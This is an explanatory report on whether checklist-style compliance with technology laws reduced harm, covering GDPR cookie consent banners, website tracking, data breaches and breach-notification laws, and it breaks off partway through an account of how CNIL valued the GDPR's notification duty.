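# Did checklist compliance with technology laws reduce harm? The record in privacy, accessibility and security, and what it predicts for AI

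## What checklist compliance is and how its effect on harm can be measured

In checklist compliance, a company proves that it meets a rule by showing that it satisfies each item on a fixed list. Many rules about technology allow this. For example, a website shows visitors a banner that asks for consent to tracking, a software supplier fills in a form on how well disabled people can use its product, and a shop that accepts payment cards completes a security questionnaire every year.

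Some of these rules are statutes, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that authorities have enforced since May 2018. Others are private standards, such as the security requirements that card companies write for shops and enforce by contract. All of them are meant to prevent harm, such as a stolen card number, a leaked medical record or a website that a blind person cannot use. Whether they succeed is an empirical question that now also applies to AI, because the EU's AI Act uses the same method for AI systems in hiring and credit scoring.

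Proving compliance is generally called conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary of the field, defines it as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, such as one in a regulation or technical standard. The definition does not mention harm, so even a faultless assessment shows a buyer only that a product meets the listed requirements, not that those requirements prevent harm.

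Assessments differ in who carries them out. In a self-declaration, the company assesses itself. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, this includes hiring a consultant who works under the company's control. A third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. The assessed company usually chooses and pays that body, which the definition does not rule out.

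The EU's 2009 toy safety directive, for example, gave toy makers two routes to market. A maker that had followed harmonised standards (European technical standards cited in the EU's Official Journal) covering all the relevant safety requirements could check its own production and declare the toy safe. If no such standards existed, or the maker had not followed them, a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a member state) had to examine the toy first.

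The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), which replaces that directive, cites an official evaluation that found the directive "generally effective in protecting children" but also found many non-compliant and unsafe toys still on sale. The new law keeps a general duty of safety alongside the detailed items, because a toy may present a hazard that no item covers. A list's coverage gap is the share of real problems that none of its items addresses.

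### From rule to harm

Several steps separate a rule from a reduction in harm. Suppose a rule requires online shops to install security updates within a month. A shop first reports that it does so. This claim may not match its practice, meaning what its staff do with the updates. Practice affects exposure, the condition that makes harm possible, which here is the number of servers an attacker could break into. The last step is the harm itself, such as customers losing money or spending weeks sorting out a stolen identity.

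So there are four things to find out: whether the claim was true, whether practice changed, whether exposure fell, and whether harm fell. Each can be true without the next being true. The shop may update every server on its inventory but leave a forgotten one running. Exposure may fall at one shop while thieves move on to another, so customers as a whole lose as much as before. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as banks getting better at blocking stolen cards.

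Most research examines only the early steps in this chain. In *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) reviewed 125 empirical papers on EU data protection law published between 1995 and March 2022. They found little or no work that tested the GDPR against its own stated objectives. Most of the data came from self-reports or public material such as privacy policies, which the reviewers attributed to ease of collection. More studies examined the right to ask a company for one's data than all the other individual rights in the law combined, and hardly any examined security. Papers on the law's wider impact mostly measured costs to business and effects on competition. In *Privacy Law's Reality Check*, a synthesis of the empirical work, Corren (2026) likewise faults researchers and regulators for focusing too narrowly on procedural compliance.

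Relying on what companies report can miss most violations. After the EU's top court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States in 2020, Zac, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance*, compared the privacy policies of more than 2,500 apps from the Spanish Google Play store with the data the apps sent abroad. They found that the two differed, and estimated that the usual methods of legal research may miss over 70% of violations. The comparison doesn't show whether the transfers harmed anyone.

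Harm is hard to count when a law also changes how much of it is reported. The GDPR obliges companies to report data breaches, which ought to make them more careful and so reduce the number of breaches. But Johnson (2022) points out in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* that the same duty also leads companies to notice and report more of the breaches they have. The reported total can therefore rise even if the law is reducing the actual number of breaches.

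### Why regulators use lists

The first advantage of a checklist is that compliance is quick to check. An inspector can see in a minute whether a toy carries the required warning, whereas finding out whether the toy injures children could take years of hospital records. A careless shop with an 8% chance of a breach each year also gets through most years without one, so a regulator who acted only on breaches would find many careless shops late or never.

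Companies like lists too, because a manufacturer can know before production starts what will pass. Another reason to use lists is to treat everyone alike. The European Union replaced its toy directive with a regulation because it wanted the safety requirements and assessment procedures to apply in the same way in every member country.

Open-ended duties are harder to enforce consistently than a checklist. Johnson writes that companies could comply with the GDPR in many ways, some of them a matter of judgement, and that regulators with little experience or precedent had to enforce it across the whole economy. Companies varied in how far they complied, and national authorities varied in how strict they were. A short list of testable items would have reduced both problems but widened the coverage gap.

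### Why practice drifts from the list

Sociologists had reasons to expect problems with checklist compliance well before any of these laws existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why schools, hospitals and companies build elaborate formal structures when researchers kept finding that daily work did not follow them. They answered that organisations adopt the policies, departments and procedures that society regards as proper, because this brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work. But general rules do not fit some particular cases, as when a conventional treatment makes little sense for a patient, so an organisation that enforced its own rules strictly would mainly produce a public record of its failures.

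Organisations get around this problem by decoupling, which means keeping the formal signs of compliance while letting daily practice differ from them. Meyer and Rowan observe that in decoupled organisations, categories replace results ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), performance figures are no longer visible, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Outsiders accept this because they also have reasons not to look closely.

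Meyer and Rowan did not regard all this as fraud. They argued that the show of good faith commits people to making things work behind the scenes, and that it may be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts. They also expected the gap to be narrower where customers and governments can inspect the product, as with a car, than where they cannot inspect it in the same way, as with a high school graduate. This suggests that technology rules will work better on visible matters, such as whether a web page works with a keyboard, than on hidden ones, such as what a company does with the data it holds. However, the 1977 article is theory with illustrations and contains no estimate of how common decoupling is.

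*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes how American employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating "symbolic structures", such as anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures. Judges came to defer to these structures as signs of compliance, even where they changed little for workers. The regulated organisations thus helped decide what the law meant. Edelman traces symbolic compliance to ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries, such as lawyers and consultants, who interpret the law for their clients. A precise checklist removes much of the ambiguity, but it doesn't supply the missing outcome measures, and it creates steady work for the intermediaries.

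In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) found the same process in privacy law. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives of companies that sell compliance products, and concluded that toothless trainings, audits and paper trails were passing for adherence to the law. Such interviews are good evidence of how compliance work proceeds inside companies, but they cannot measure how much privacy anyone lost.

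Outside checks, the obvious remedy, may have the same weakness. Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* described how auditing in Britain and North America had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. It argued that auditors tend to examine an organisation's records and control systems, which are easy to audit, and that the underlying activity can escape scrutiny. Critics asked how such effects persist and change. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, points to a model, published more than twenty years after the original thesis, in which the audit trail helps to shape the organisation that produces it.

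Goodhart's law is another reason for concern. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose that companies which train their staff in security suffer fewer breaches because the companies that bother with training take security seriously in general. If a regulator then adds training to the checklist and every company buys the cheapest course that counts, training is no longer a good sign that a company is careful. Unlike in decoupling, the companies have done what they claim, but the link between that practice and their exposure to breaches has broken down.

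The theories indicate where to look for failure, but they don't prove that checklists fail, because a company that adopts a procedure for show may still end up following it. Finding out whether checklists fail requires comparing companies under a rule with companies outside it, and the simplest comparison of this kind is misleading.

### Why certified companies look safer

Suppose a hypothetical security certificate has no effect on breaches. Each year, 3% of careful firms and 8% of careless firms suffer a breach, whether or not they are certified. Careful firms are more likely to apply, so they make up 80% of certified firms but only 20% of uncertified ones. Among 1,000 certified and 1,000 uncertified firms, the breaches in a single year would be distributed as follows.

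| | Careful firms | Careless firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 24 breaches among 800 | 16 breaches among 200 | 40 breaches (4%) |
| Uncertified | 6 breaches among 200 | 64 breaches among 800 | 70 breaches (7%) |

The certified firms have 43% fewer breaches, but certification caused none of that difference, which existed beforehand. This is called a selection effect. A bigger sample would only measure the same misleading gap more precisely. The gap would vanish if researchers compared equally careful firms, but the available data seldom record how careful a firm is. Researchers can adjust for size and industry, but this removes the bias only to the extent that size and industry correlate with carefulness.

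Selection can also have the opposite effect and make a useful certificate look harmful. Suppose the certificate cuts every firm's risk by a quarter, but large customers demand it mainly from suppliers they distrust, so that 80% of certified firms are careless and 80% of uncertified ones are careful. The certified group then has a breach rate of 5.25%, compared with 4% for the rest.

### Designs that do better

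Difference-in-differences addresses part of the problem. Researchers measure how much an outcome changes after a rule takes effect among companies the rule covers, then subtract the change over the same period among companies it doesn't cover. This removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups, but the estimate is right only if the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule.

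A firm that seeks a certificate in the same month that it hires its first competent security chief breaks that condition. The GDPR is also hard to study because it affected almost everyone. Johnson notes that it covers even a Canadian online shop that ships to Europe, and that international companies often extended their European changes to the whole world. If the comparison group also improves, subtracting its change hides part of the effect. Some researchers have therefore compared websites with themselves a year earlier, while others have used foreign travel sites that run separate versions for each country. Even a sound estimate may measure the effect of a rule that authorities barely enforced, and Johnson warns against treating it as a finding about the law as written.

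In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which companies must meet a requirement or undergo an inspection. The two groups then have roughly the same mix of careful and careless companies, so if harm later differs between them by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to the requirement or inspection.

Researchers have run such trials on auditors and on workplace inspections. Trials that measure rare harms need large samples. To detect a fall in the share of firms breached each year from 4% to 3%, at conventional levels of significance and power, a trial needs about 5,300 firms in each group. That is one reason to measure an earlier link in the chain from compliance to harm. A field experiment on GDPR consent, included in Li and colleagues' review, measured how many of 33,629 households served by a telecoms company agreed to various uses of their data.

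A planted-flaw test measures how well an assessor finds defects. The researcher builds something with known defects, such as an online shop with security holes, and submits it for assessment as an ordinary client would. The share of those defects that the assessor catches shows how far a pass can be trusted.

Such a test costs little, needs no comparison group and avoids the selection effect, because it does not compare careful clients with careless ones. It covers only the first link of the chain. If an assessor misses half the planted holes, the passes it issues mean little, but other data are needed to show how many real shops have such holes and how often thieves use them.

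## Cookie consent banners: what websites did with the consent rule

Researchers can easily test consent banners from outside by clicking "reject" on thousands of websites and recording which tracking cookies the sites still set. Several teams have done this, so the evidence covers both what a banner shows visitors and what the website does after the visitor makes a choice.

### What the law requires

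The rule behind the banners is older than the GDPR. Since 2009, the EU's ePrivacy Directive has required websites to get a visitor's consent before storing or reading information on the visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for the service. A website needs consent for an advertising cookie, but not for one that remembers what is in a shopping basket.

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, argue that these requirements changed little about what websites had to do, and that fear of the new fines better explains the rush to put up banners in 2018.

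Neither law prescribes a banner with a reject button. Courts and regulators worked out the details later. In the Planet49 case, the EU's top court ruled that a pre-ticked box is not consent. In 2023 a task force of European data protection authorities objected to banners that offer "accept" without "reject".

The authorities disagree on other details. The French authority treats closing a banner as a refusal, while the Swedish authority does not. The Danish authority objects to using green as a nudge, but few others have expressed a view on colours. A company with customers in several countries therefore has to work from slightly different lists.

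### What happens when a page loads

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in the browser, which sends it back on later visits. Many pages contain scripts from other companies, such as Google's analytics service, and these scripts may store a cookie containing an identification number. If another website carries a script from the same company, that company can recognise the browser and add the visit to its record.

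Most banners come from a consent management platform, a company that supplies websites with ready-made banners. The platform's script has to run before any tracking script. It checks whether the visitor has already answered, works out which country they are in, and shows the banner the site's owner chose for that country. Meanwhile, it holds back the tracking scripts, which the owner must have labelled in the page's code as, for example, "analytics" or "advertising".

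Once the visitor answers, the platform records the answer in its own cookie and lets only the permitted scripts run. Many websites belong to an advertising industry scheme called the Transparency and Consent Framework. On these sites the platform also writes the answer in a standard code that advertisers' scripts can read.

A consent banner can fail to block trackers in several ways while looking the same to visitors. Tang, Bui and Shin (2025), in *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, studied the instructions that two large consent platforms give their customers. If a site owner forgets to label a script, or puts the platform's script below a tracker in the code, the tracker runs whatever the visitor chooses. Platforms scan their customers' sites for cookies, but the scans can miss those that appear only in certain places, such as with an embedded video, and visitors cannot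 refuse a cookie that is missing from the platform's list.

### How many banners let people refuse

In August and September 2024, Nouwens and colleagues loaded 254,148 websites from 31 countries, including up to 10,000 of the most popular national sites in each. They found a banner on 67% of the sites. A banner counted as minimally compliant if its first screen showed accept and reject buttons of similar prominence, no optional use of data was ticked in advance, and visitors could choose between uses. Only 15% of the banners passed. The most common failing was the lack of a reject button on the first screen, where 88% of banners had a way to accept and 45% had a way to refuse.

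The trend is more encouraging. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites where they detected a banner throughout the period, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024.

The 15% from Nouwens and colleagues and the 31% from Dimova and colleagues describe almost the same month, and differing definitions account for most of the gap. Dimova and colleagues counted a reject option even if it was much harder to see than the accept button. On that looser test, the Nouwens figure rises to 45%, above the Dimova figure. Labels may explain part of the remaining gap. Nouwens and colleagues counted "accept only necessary cookies" as a refusal, and such wording made up 27% of their reject options. Without it,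 their figure would be about 33%.

The archives add some uncertainty, because they captured the pages from American addresses and the software found only about half of the banners that a person could see. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024), by a third team, used live sites from a March 2023 list of popular sites. It found a reject button on 43% of banners that had an accept button, which is close to the 45% result. It seems safe to say that reject buttons went from rare to fairly common in six years, and that most banners still lacked one.

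### Regulators or platforms?

The two studies seem to disagree about the cause. Dimova and colleagues credit regulators and website owners, and conclude that the platforms contributed little. Nouwens and colleagues find that the choice of platform had a large effect, while fines and official guidance had little. Vincent Toubiana, a co-author of the Dimova paper, works for the French data protection authority, the CNIL, whose enforcement the paper assesses.

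Dimova and colleagues compared 23 countries and found that the share of banners with a reject option was higher where the regulator had handled more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42) and where it had published guidance (0.62). Nouwens and colleagues compared individual websites. They found that guidance raised the compliance rate by 2.8 percentage points and accounted for 0.8% of the variation in compliance between sites, while a history of fines made no detectable difference.

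The 0.8% figure could never have been large, because most of the variation is between websites in the same country, which all have the same regulator. A rough calculation from the study's country figures suggests that all the differences between countries explain only about 3% of the variation. Guidance would then account for more than a quarter of what a national regulator could explain.

In the same figures, compliance averaged about 18% in countries whose authorities had issued both guidance and fines, compared with 11% elsewhere. The two papers' data therefore agree much more closely than their conclusions do. The researchers also warn that their result does not prove fines are ineffective, because no complete record of fines exists.

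These findings don't show that regulators caused the difference, because countries with active authorities may also have more privacy-conscious companies. Some countries also don't fit the pattern. Slovakia had no recorded cookie cases or guidance, yet it ranked second for compliance in the larger study. The Dutch authority published guidance as early as 2019, but only 9% of Dutch banners complied.

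Changes within one country are better evidence. The CNIL published recommendations on cookies in 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to follow them. Dimova and colleagues found no jump in the number of French sites with a reject button at either point. Then, on 31 December 2021, the CNIL fined Google and Facebook for offering an accept button but no equally easy way to refuse. The number of French sites with a reject option rose sharply by March 2022, and again by September, after Google announced a new banner. Most of the sites that changed had not paid a fine.

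This suggests that in France guidance did little until a large fine backed it up, even though guidance has the stronger correlation across countries. Comparing countries is also difficult because Google changed its banner across the EU. A French decision may therefore have improved banners in places like Slovakia and made the French authority look less effective by comparison.

Complaints seem to have worked as well. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, targeted about 500 websites that used banners from a platform called OneTrust. According to Dimova and colleagues, 42% of them had fixed their problems by August. Among all OneTrust sites in the archive, the share with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, although banners from other suppliers also improved over the same period.

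Both teams found very large differences between platforms. Nouwens and colleagues report compliance of 65% for banners from the shop-building service Shopify, 41% for OneTrust, 17% for Usercentrics and 8% for CookieYes. They estimate that the choice of platform explains 17.8% of the variation between sites.

That estimate is probably too high. Its sample size matches the 270,369 sites that the researchers tried to visit, which suggests that sites without a banner were counted as non-compliant sites with no platform. In a rough recalculation using only sites with banners and the paper's figures for the 20 platforms it lists, the platform still accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

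Dimova and colleagues asked instead who was behind the improvement. Sites that built their own banners improved at about the same times as sites that bought them. If the platforms had pushed their customers to comply after the French fines, nearly all the customers of at least one large platform should have ended up with a reject button, but this never happened. Even at Cookiebot, the best of the large platforms in the study, only 55% of customers had one in 2024.

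These findings are compatible. A website's owner decides whether to change the banner, often under legal pressure, and the platform's default settings influence the result. Some of the difference between platforms must also come from selection, because owners who want to comply will look for a platform that makes it easy. Nobody has yet separated the effect of defaults from selection, for example by tracking existing customers after a platform changed its defaults.

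Platforms have a commercial reason not to push for compliance. Their customers want visitors to accept, and some platforms offer tools for testing which version of a banner gets the most consent. Nouwens and colleagues therefore want regulators to pursue platforms directly. Three companies supply 37% of the platform-made banners they found, so changing a few default settings could affect tens of thousands of websites.

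### What a reject button does to people's choices

When a banner's first page has no opt-out button, most people who want to refuse don't find another way. In a 2020 field experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, removing the button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, for instance from 55% to 77%. Visitors opened the second page, where the option to refuse had moved, only 6.9% of the time.

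The experiment had only 40 participants, so its estimate is imprecise, but Nouwens and colleagues list three later studies of the same change, which found increases of 13, 19 and 30 percentage points. The starting rates varied from about 60% to 83%, but the effect went in the same direction every time.

Smaller design features also matter. In one experiment, people were between five and twelve times more likely to refuse when the option to do so was a button than when it was a link in the text. Experiments have found mixed results on whether highlighting the accept button in a stronger colour has any effect.

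The reject button is a sensible checklist item because regulators can see whether it is there and it changes what a substantial share of visitors choose. It reduces tracking only if the website follows their choice.

### What websites do after a refusal

Bouhoula and colleagues built software that reads a banner, clicks each available option in turn, browses a few more pages and then classifies the cookies it received. They started from a list of 97,090 websites popular in the EU and the UK. To avoid false accusations, they counted a site as tracking only if it set at least two advertising or analytics cookies.

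Of the 48,843 sites with a banner, 73.4% set tracking cookies before the visitor had done anything. A reject button appeared on 16,231 of the sites, and 65.4% of those set tracking cookies after the software clicked it. That left only about 5,600 sites with a reject button where the software found no tracking after clicking it.

The researchers checked 500 sites by hand. The software had flagged 54 of them for ignoring a refusal, 49 correctly, and had missed another 29 that did so. The true share is therefore probably above 65.4%. Some sites claim that they have a "legitimate interest" in the data and so don't need consent. The European task force has rejected that argument for cookies, and only 16.2% of the sites that ignored refusals relied on it.

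Popular websites had better banners and worse behaviour:

| Share of sites, by popularity rank | Top 1,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 100,000 | Up to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking cookies but no banner | 24.4% | 34.4% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| Accept button but no reject button | 54.6% | 57.6% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Reject button, but tracking after a refusal | 70.1% | 64.2% | 56.1% | 57.2% |

Bouhoula and colleagues describe the banners of popular sites as a façade. This fits Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling, but the façade may not be deliberate. A large news site may carry scripts from dozens of companies, and a single unlabelled script could make it fail the test, so popular sites might do worse even if their owners were as careful as others. The cookie counts don't show whether a failure was careless or intentional, and the researchers suspect a mixture of both.

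Checking a website's consent records can give very different results from checking its cookies. In 2020 Matte and colleagues examined whether sites in the advertising industry's consent scheme stored visitors' answers correctly, and reported that 5% ignored a refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues examined the cookies themselves on 2,548 sites in the same scheme and found tracking after a refusal on 81.9%. The samples and dates differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the method. An auditor who inspected only the consent log would have passed most of these sites.

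Tang and colleagues applied a stricter test to 1,312 websites that used banners from two large suppliers. They visited each site ten times from each of eight places around the world. From Ireland, 86% of the sites used at least one cookie that the software had refused, and under 4% followed its choices for every cookie. These violation rates are higher than Bouhoula's partly because a single violation in ten visits was enough for a site to fail.

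Only 4% of the websites passed, but a site that breaks the rule can still track its visitors less than it would without one. The same websites set about 25 cookies on average for a visitor in Ireland and 64 for one in Michigan, which has no comparable privacy law. Owners can choose separate banner settings for each region, and European visitors more often got a banner that required them to opt in. Advertisers' greater interest in Americans may also explain some of the difference.

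Withdrawing consent later works badly too. In 2024, Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues accepted cookies on some of the world's most popular websites and then withdrew consent, as reported in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*. Advertising or analytics cookies remained on 69 of the 120 sites where they could check. In a larger sample of sites with platform-made banners, 101 of 136 sent the visitor's acceptance to outside companies but did not notify them of the withdrawal.

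Regulators have said little about how a website should pass on a visitor's withdrawal of consent, which may be one reason so few do. Visitors can't tell when a website fails to pass it on, because the settings page shows their new choice either way.

More recent work finds that the obvious defects are giving way to subtler ones. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) sampled 14,000 websites with a tool called UMBRA and extracted banners from 1,960 of them. It no longer found banners whose only option was to accept, which it attributes to fines. But on 61% of the European banners, refusing took more clicks than accepting or was not possible at all. Some sites now charge users to refuse, in one case €36.

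In tests of the UMBRA tool, 58% of sites still set cookies from outside companies after the visitor had opted out. UMBRA counts all such cookies, including some that may not need consent, so its figure is weaker evidence than Bouhoula's, but it supports the same conclusion.

A tracking cookie exposes people to possible harm but is not itself a harm. None of these researchers checked whether the data collected led anyone to pay a higher price, lose an opportunity or suffer in some other way. They showed that the consent banner, the visible part of the rule, spread much faster than the part that protects people.

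### Moving the choice into the browser

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving much of the consent process from websites to browsers. A new Article 88b of the GDPR, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would let people set their preference once in the browser, which would send it to each website in machine-readable form. Websites would have to respect it. As of June 2026, the proposal still needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

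Dimova and colleagues support a common signal, which would reduce the variety of banners, make supervision simpler and leave platforms less room for manipulative designs. The experiments on buttons strengthen the case, because websites could no longer shift people's answers by 20 points through the way they design the question. People would also face fewer requests, and some evidence suggests that they stop thinking about banners after seeing only a couple.

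One objection is that browser makers would gain the power that websites lose. Someone still has to word the question and choose the default, as Apple does with its tracking prompt for iPhone apps. Google, which makes the most popular browser, also earns money from advertising. Another objection is that the Commission's text exempts media companies when they provide media services, although news sites are among the sites with the most trackers.

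The more serious problem is that a signal replaces only the banner. Websites would still run the same unlabelled scripts, and those that ignore a user's click can ignore the signal too. Kancherla and colleagues cite research that found websites did not honour opt-outs passed on through the advertising industry's system under California's privacy law.

A standard signal would at least make such failures easier to find. Bouhoula and colleagues needed three machine-learning models to read banners in eleven languages and work out what to click. With Article 88b in force, a regulator could send the same refusal to every website in the country and count the cookies each site set in response. The proposal's effect on tracking would depend largely on whether regulators did this and fined the sites that ignored the refusal.

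## Tracking, data breaches and fraud after the privacy rules

The GDPR requires more than consent banners. Companies must also keep personal data secure and report breaches, and authorities can fine them up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. If tracking or fraud fell after 2018, the banners may therefore have had little to do with it.

Researchers have measured how many trackers websites use, how many data breaches occur, and how many people report fraud or identity theft. These outcomes are closer to harm than banner design is. The most detailed evidence on fraud comes from a rule Apple imposed on iPhone apps in 2021, not from the GDPR.

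### Trackers on websites

Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2026), in *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking*, counted the trackers on 294 websites every month from May 2017 to December 2019. A tracker is software that does a job for the website, such as showing adverts or measuring visits, and also collects data about visitors. The counts came from users of privacy tools that recognise trackers as a page loads. They classed a site as European if it had an EU address, such as one ending in .de, or drew more visitors from the EU than from elsewhere.

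Tracking rose on both European and other sites after the GDPR. European sites averaged 16.6 trackers before it and 22.8 afterwards, while the other sites went from 9.3 to 19.4. If the European sites had added as many trackers as the others, they would have averaged 26.7. They had about four fewer than that, a reduction of 14.79%.

The size of the effect depends on what would have happened without the law. European sites started with nearly twice as many trackers, so the other sites may have been catching up, although Miller and colleagues found that the two groups moved roughly in parallel before the GDPR. If trackers would otherwise have grown by the same percentage in both groups, the law achieved more than the headline figure suggests. An analysis comparing percentages estimates a reduction of about 39%. But in a much larger sample of 29,735 websites, the GDPR removed only about one tracker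 per site.

Advertising trackers, the most common kind, did not fall significantly. Trackers that both collect and share personal data fell by 2.2 per site, the change that matters most for privacy. But trackers that the researchers class as essential, such as services that deliver images and scripts, account for about 1.2 of the overall fall of four per site. Websites may use these without consent, so visitors' answers to a consent banner cannot explain that part of the fall.

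The count also includes any tracker that the privacy tools detected on a site, even if most visitors never received it. A website's count could therefore stay the same after it began to honour every refusal. The figures measure the software that websites use, and may miss some of the benefit to people who click "reject".

News sites, which depend heavily on advertising, showed no significant fall. Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of the GDPR on Content Providers*, followed 909 news and media websites in the EU and the United States. At first the sites set fewer cookies from outside companies and tracked visitors less, but tracking on the European sites rose again several months later. The sites that cut tracking most, and for longest, had few European visitors and so had little to lose.

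That finding comes from a working paper, and later versions emphasize other results. According to Miller and colleagues, a 2024 version found 27.4% less cookie-based tracking on EU sites. The published article, *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2026), concludes that European news sites changed how they collected data and still produced content and engaged audiences about as well as American ones.

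Tracking can fall, return to its old level and still be lower than it would have been without the law, so a rebound does not rule out a lasting effect. Tracking may have followed the same pattern after enforcement. Miller (2025), in *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?*, reports that the number of trackers fell after Google received a €50 million fine in 2019, then rebounded.

### Breaches at companies under the GDPR

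A data breach is closer to harm than a tracking cookie, because someone who should not have the data now has it. In *Regulating Data*, an article in the Journal of Business Finance and Accounting, Fabio Motoki and Jedson Pinto studied breaches at 1,013 American companies, many of which had to comply with the GDPR because they handled Europeans' data. According to the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, the law led to about ten fewer breaches a year, which kept up to 34 million records from leaking.

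The fall was mainly in breaches from hacking and malware, and companies under the GDPR also invested more in protecting data than other companies did. Both findings suggest that the law's security duties and the threat of fines caused the fall. Consent banners don't stop hackers, and if people who refuse tracking leave companies with less data to lose, that could make breaches smaller but not less frequent.

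The security duty also differs from a checklist because it requires companies to achieve a level of security appropriate to the risk but leaves most of the choice of measures to them. If the estimate is right, this duty, one of the more open-ended parts of the GDPR, is the part with the best evidence of preventing breaches.

The estimate warrants caution. The researchers used healthcare, banking and insurance companies as the comparison group because strict American data laws already covered them. If hackers targeted hospitals or insurers more in those years for unrelated reasons, breaches at the other companies would have fallen by comparison even if the GDPR had no effect. The number of events was also small, with only 62 breaches in the analysis of investors' reactions.

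The study counts breaches that companies reported, and the GDPR's reporting duty may itself raise that number. Heavier penalties could instead lead companies to hide breaches, which would make the law look more effective than it was.

There is less evidence on security practice in Europe. *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025), by the French data protection authority CNIL, cites a survey of French companies with at least ten employees. In 2015, 14.2% had updated their security protocols within the previous year. The share rose to 18.3% in 2019, then fell to 12.1% in 2022. CNIL credits the GDPR with the rise, but the survey has no comparison with companies not subject to it, and the share was lower in 2022 than in 2015.

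Compliance was expensive for the American companies. Those exposed to the law lost between $42 billion and $76 billion in market value in the week when authorities began to enforce it. The breaches they avoided would have cost them only $205 million to $561 million a year. Neither figure includes the cost to people whose records would have leaked.

### Laws that make companies disclose a breach

The GDPR requires companies to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, and to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. American states began passing similar laws in 2003, and all fifty had one by 2018. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet have one.

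Disclosing data breaches could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who learn that thieves have their details can cancel cards or watch their accounts, and companies that expect a breach to become public have more reason to prevent one.

CNIL cites two estimates of the combined effect. A 2011 study by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found that breach notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%, and a 2020 study by Bisogni and Asghari found a 2.5% reduction. Both figures measure notification as a single policy, although the laws differ in what a company must disclose, to whom, and after which breaches.

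Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* estimated the effect of each of these provisions separately, using a method called synthetic control. The method compares each state that adopts a provision with a weighted average of other states, chosen so that identity theft reports followed the same path in both before adoption. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after adoption.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
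|---|---|
| Companies must notify the people affected | 3–5% fewer |
| People can sue over violations | 3–5% fewer |
| Companies must also notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| The duty covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Companies must disclose even low-risk breaches | About 5% more |

The last row is surprising because more disclosure went with more identity theft. People who receive many letters about harmless breaches may stop reading them and miss the one that matters. Or the letters may lead people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have overlooked. Reports alone cannot show which explanation is right. If the letters make victims more likely to report, the other estimates are probably too low.

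Kesari also concludes that provisions that help people protect themselves work better than those that rely on damage to a company's reputation. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) supports this, though not very strongly. It tested whether shoppers went elsewhere after the American home improvement chain Home Depot disclosed in 2014 that criminals had stolen 56 million of its customers' card numbers. Telang also worked on the 2011 study that found a 6.1% reduction in identity theft.

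The researchers compared 20 weeks of sales at the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main rival, with sales at the 114 stores farther away, because angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. They found no drop in sales, and suggest that disclosure laws may be ineffective because customers do not punish the company.

However, the data could not rule out a substantial loss, because the margin of error on the main sales estimate included a fall of about 16%. The estimate for store visits was more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The study also covers one retailer and only one of the ways disclosure might work. It did not examine identity theft or security spending. Investors may react even if shoppers don't. Motoki and Pinto found that companies under the GDPR lost up to 5.3% more of their share price from a breach than other companies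 did.

### How CNIL arrived at €1.4 billion

CNIL used the 2.5% and 6.1% estimates to put a value on the GDPR's own notification duty. It started with a survey of 6,394 people in six European countries, in which victims reported their losses from identity theft. Theft involving a bank account, for example, cost victims an average of between €203 and €1,396 and took up six to ten hours of their time.

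CNIL converted the hours into money using the median wage. It assumed that 8% of people in the EU had been victims, multiplied by the number of adult internet users, and got a total cost of €6 billion to €15 billion over four years. A 2.5% reduction would save about €405 million, and a 6.1% reduction about €988 million. Those savings imply a total of about €16 billion, slightly above CNIL's range.

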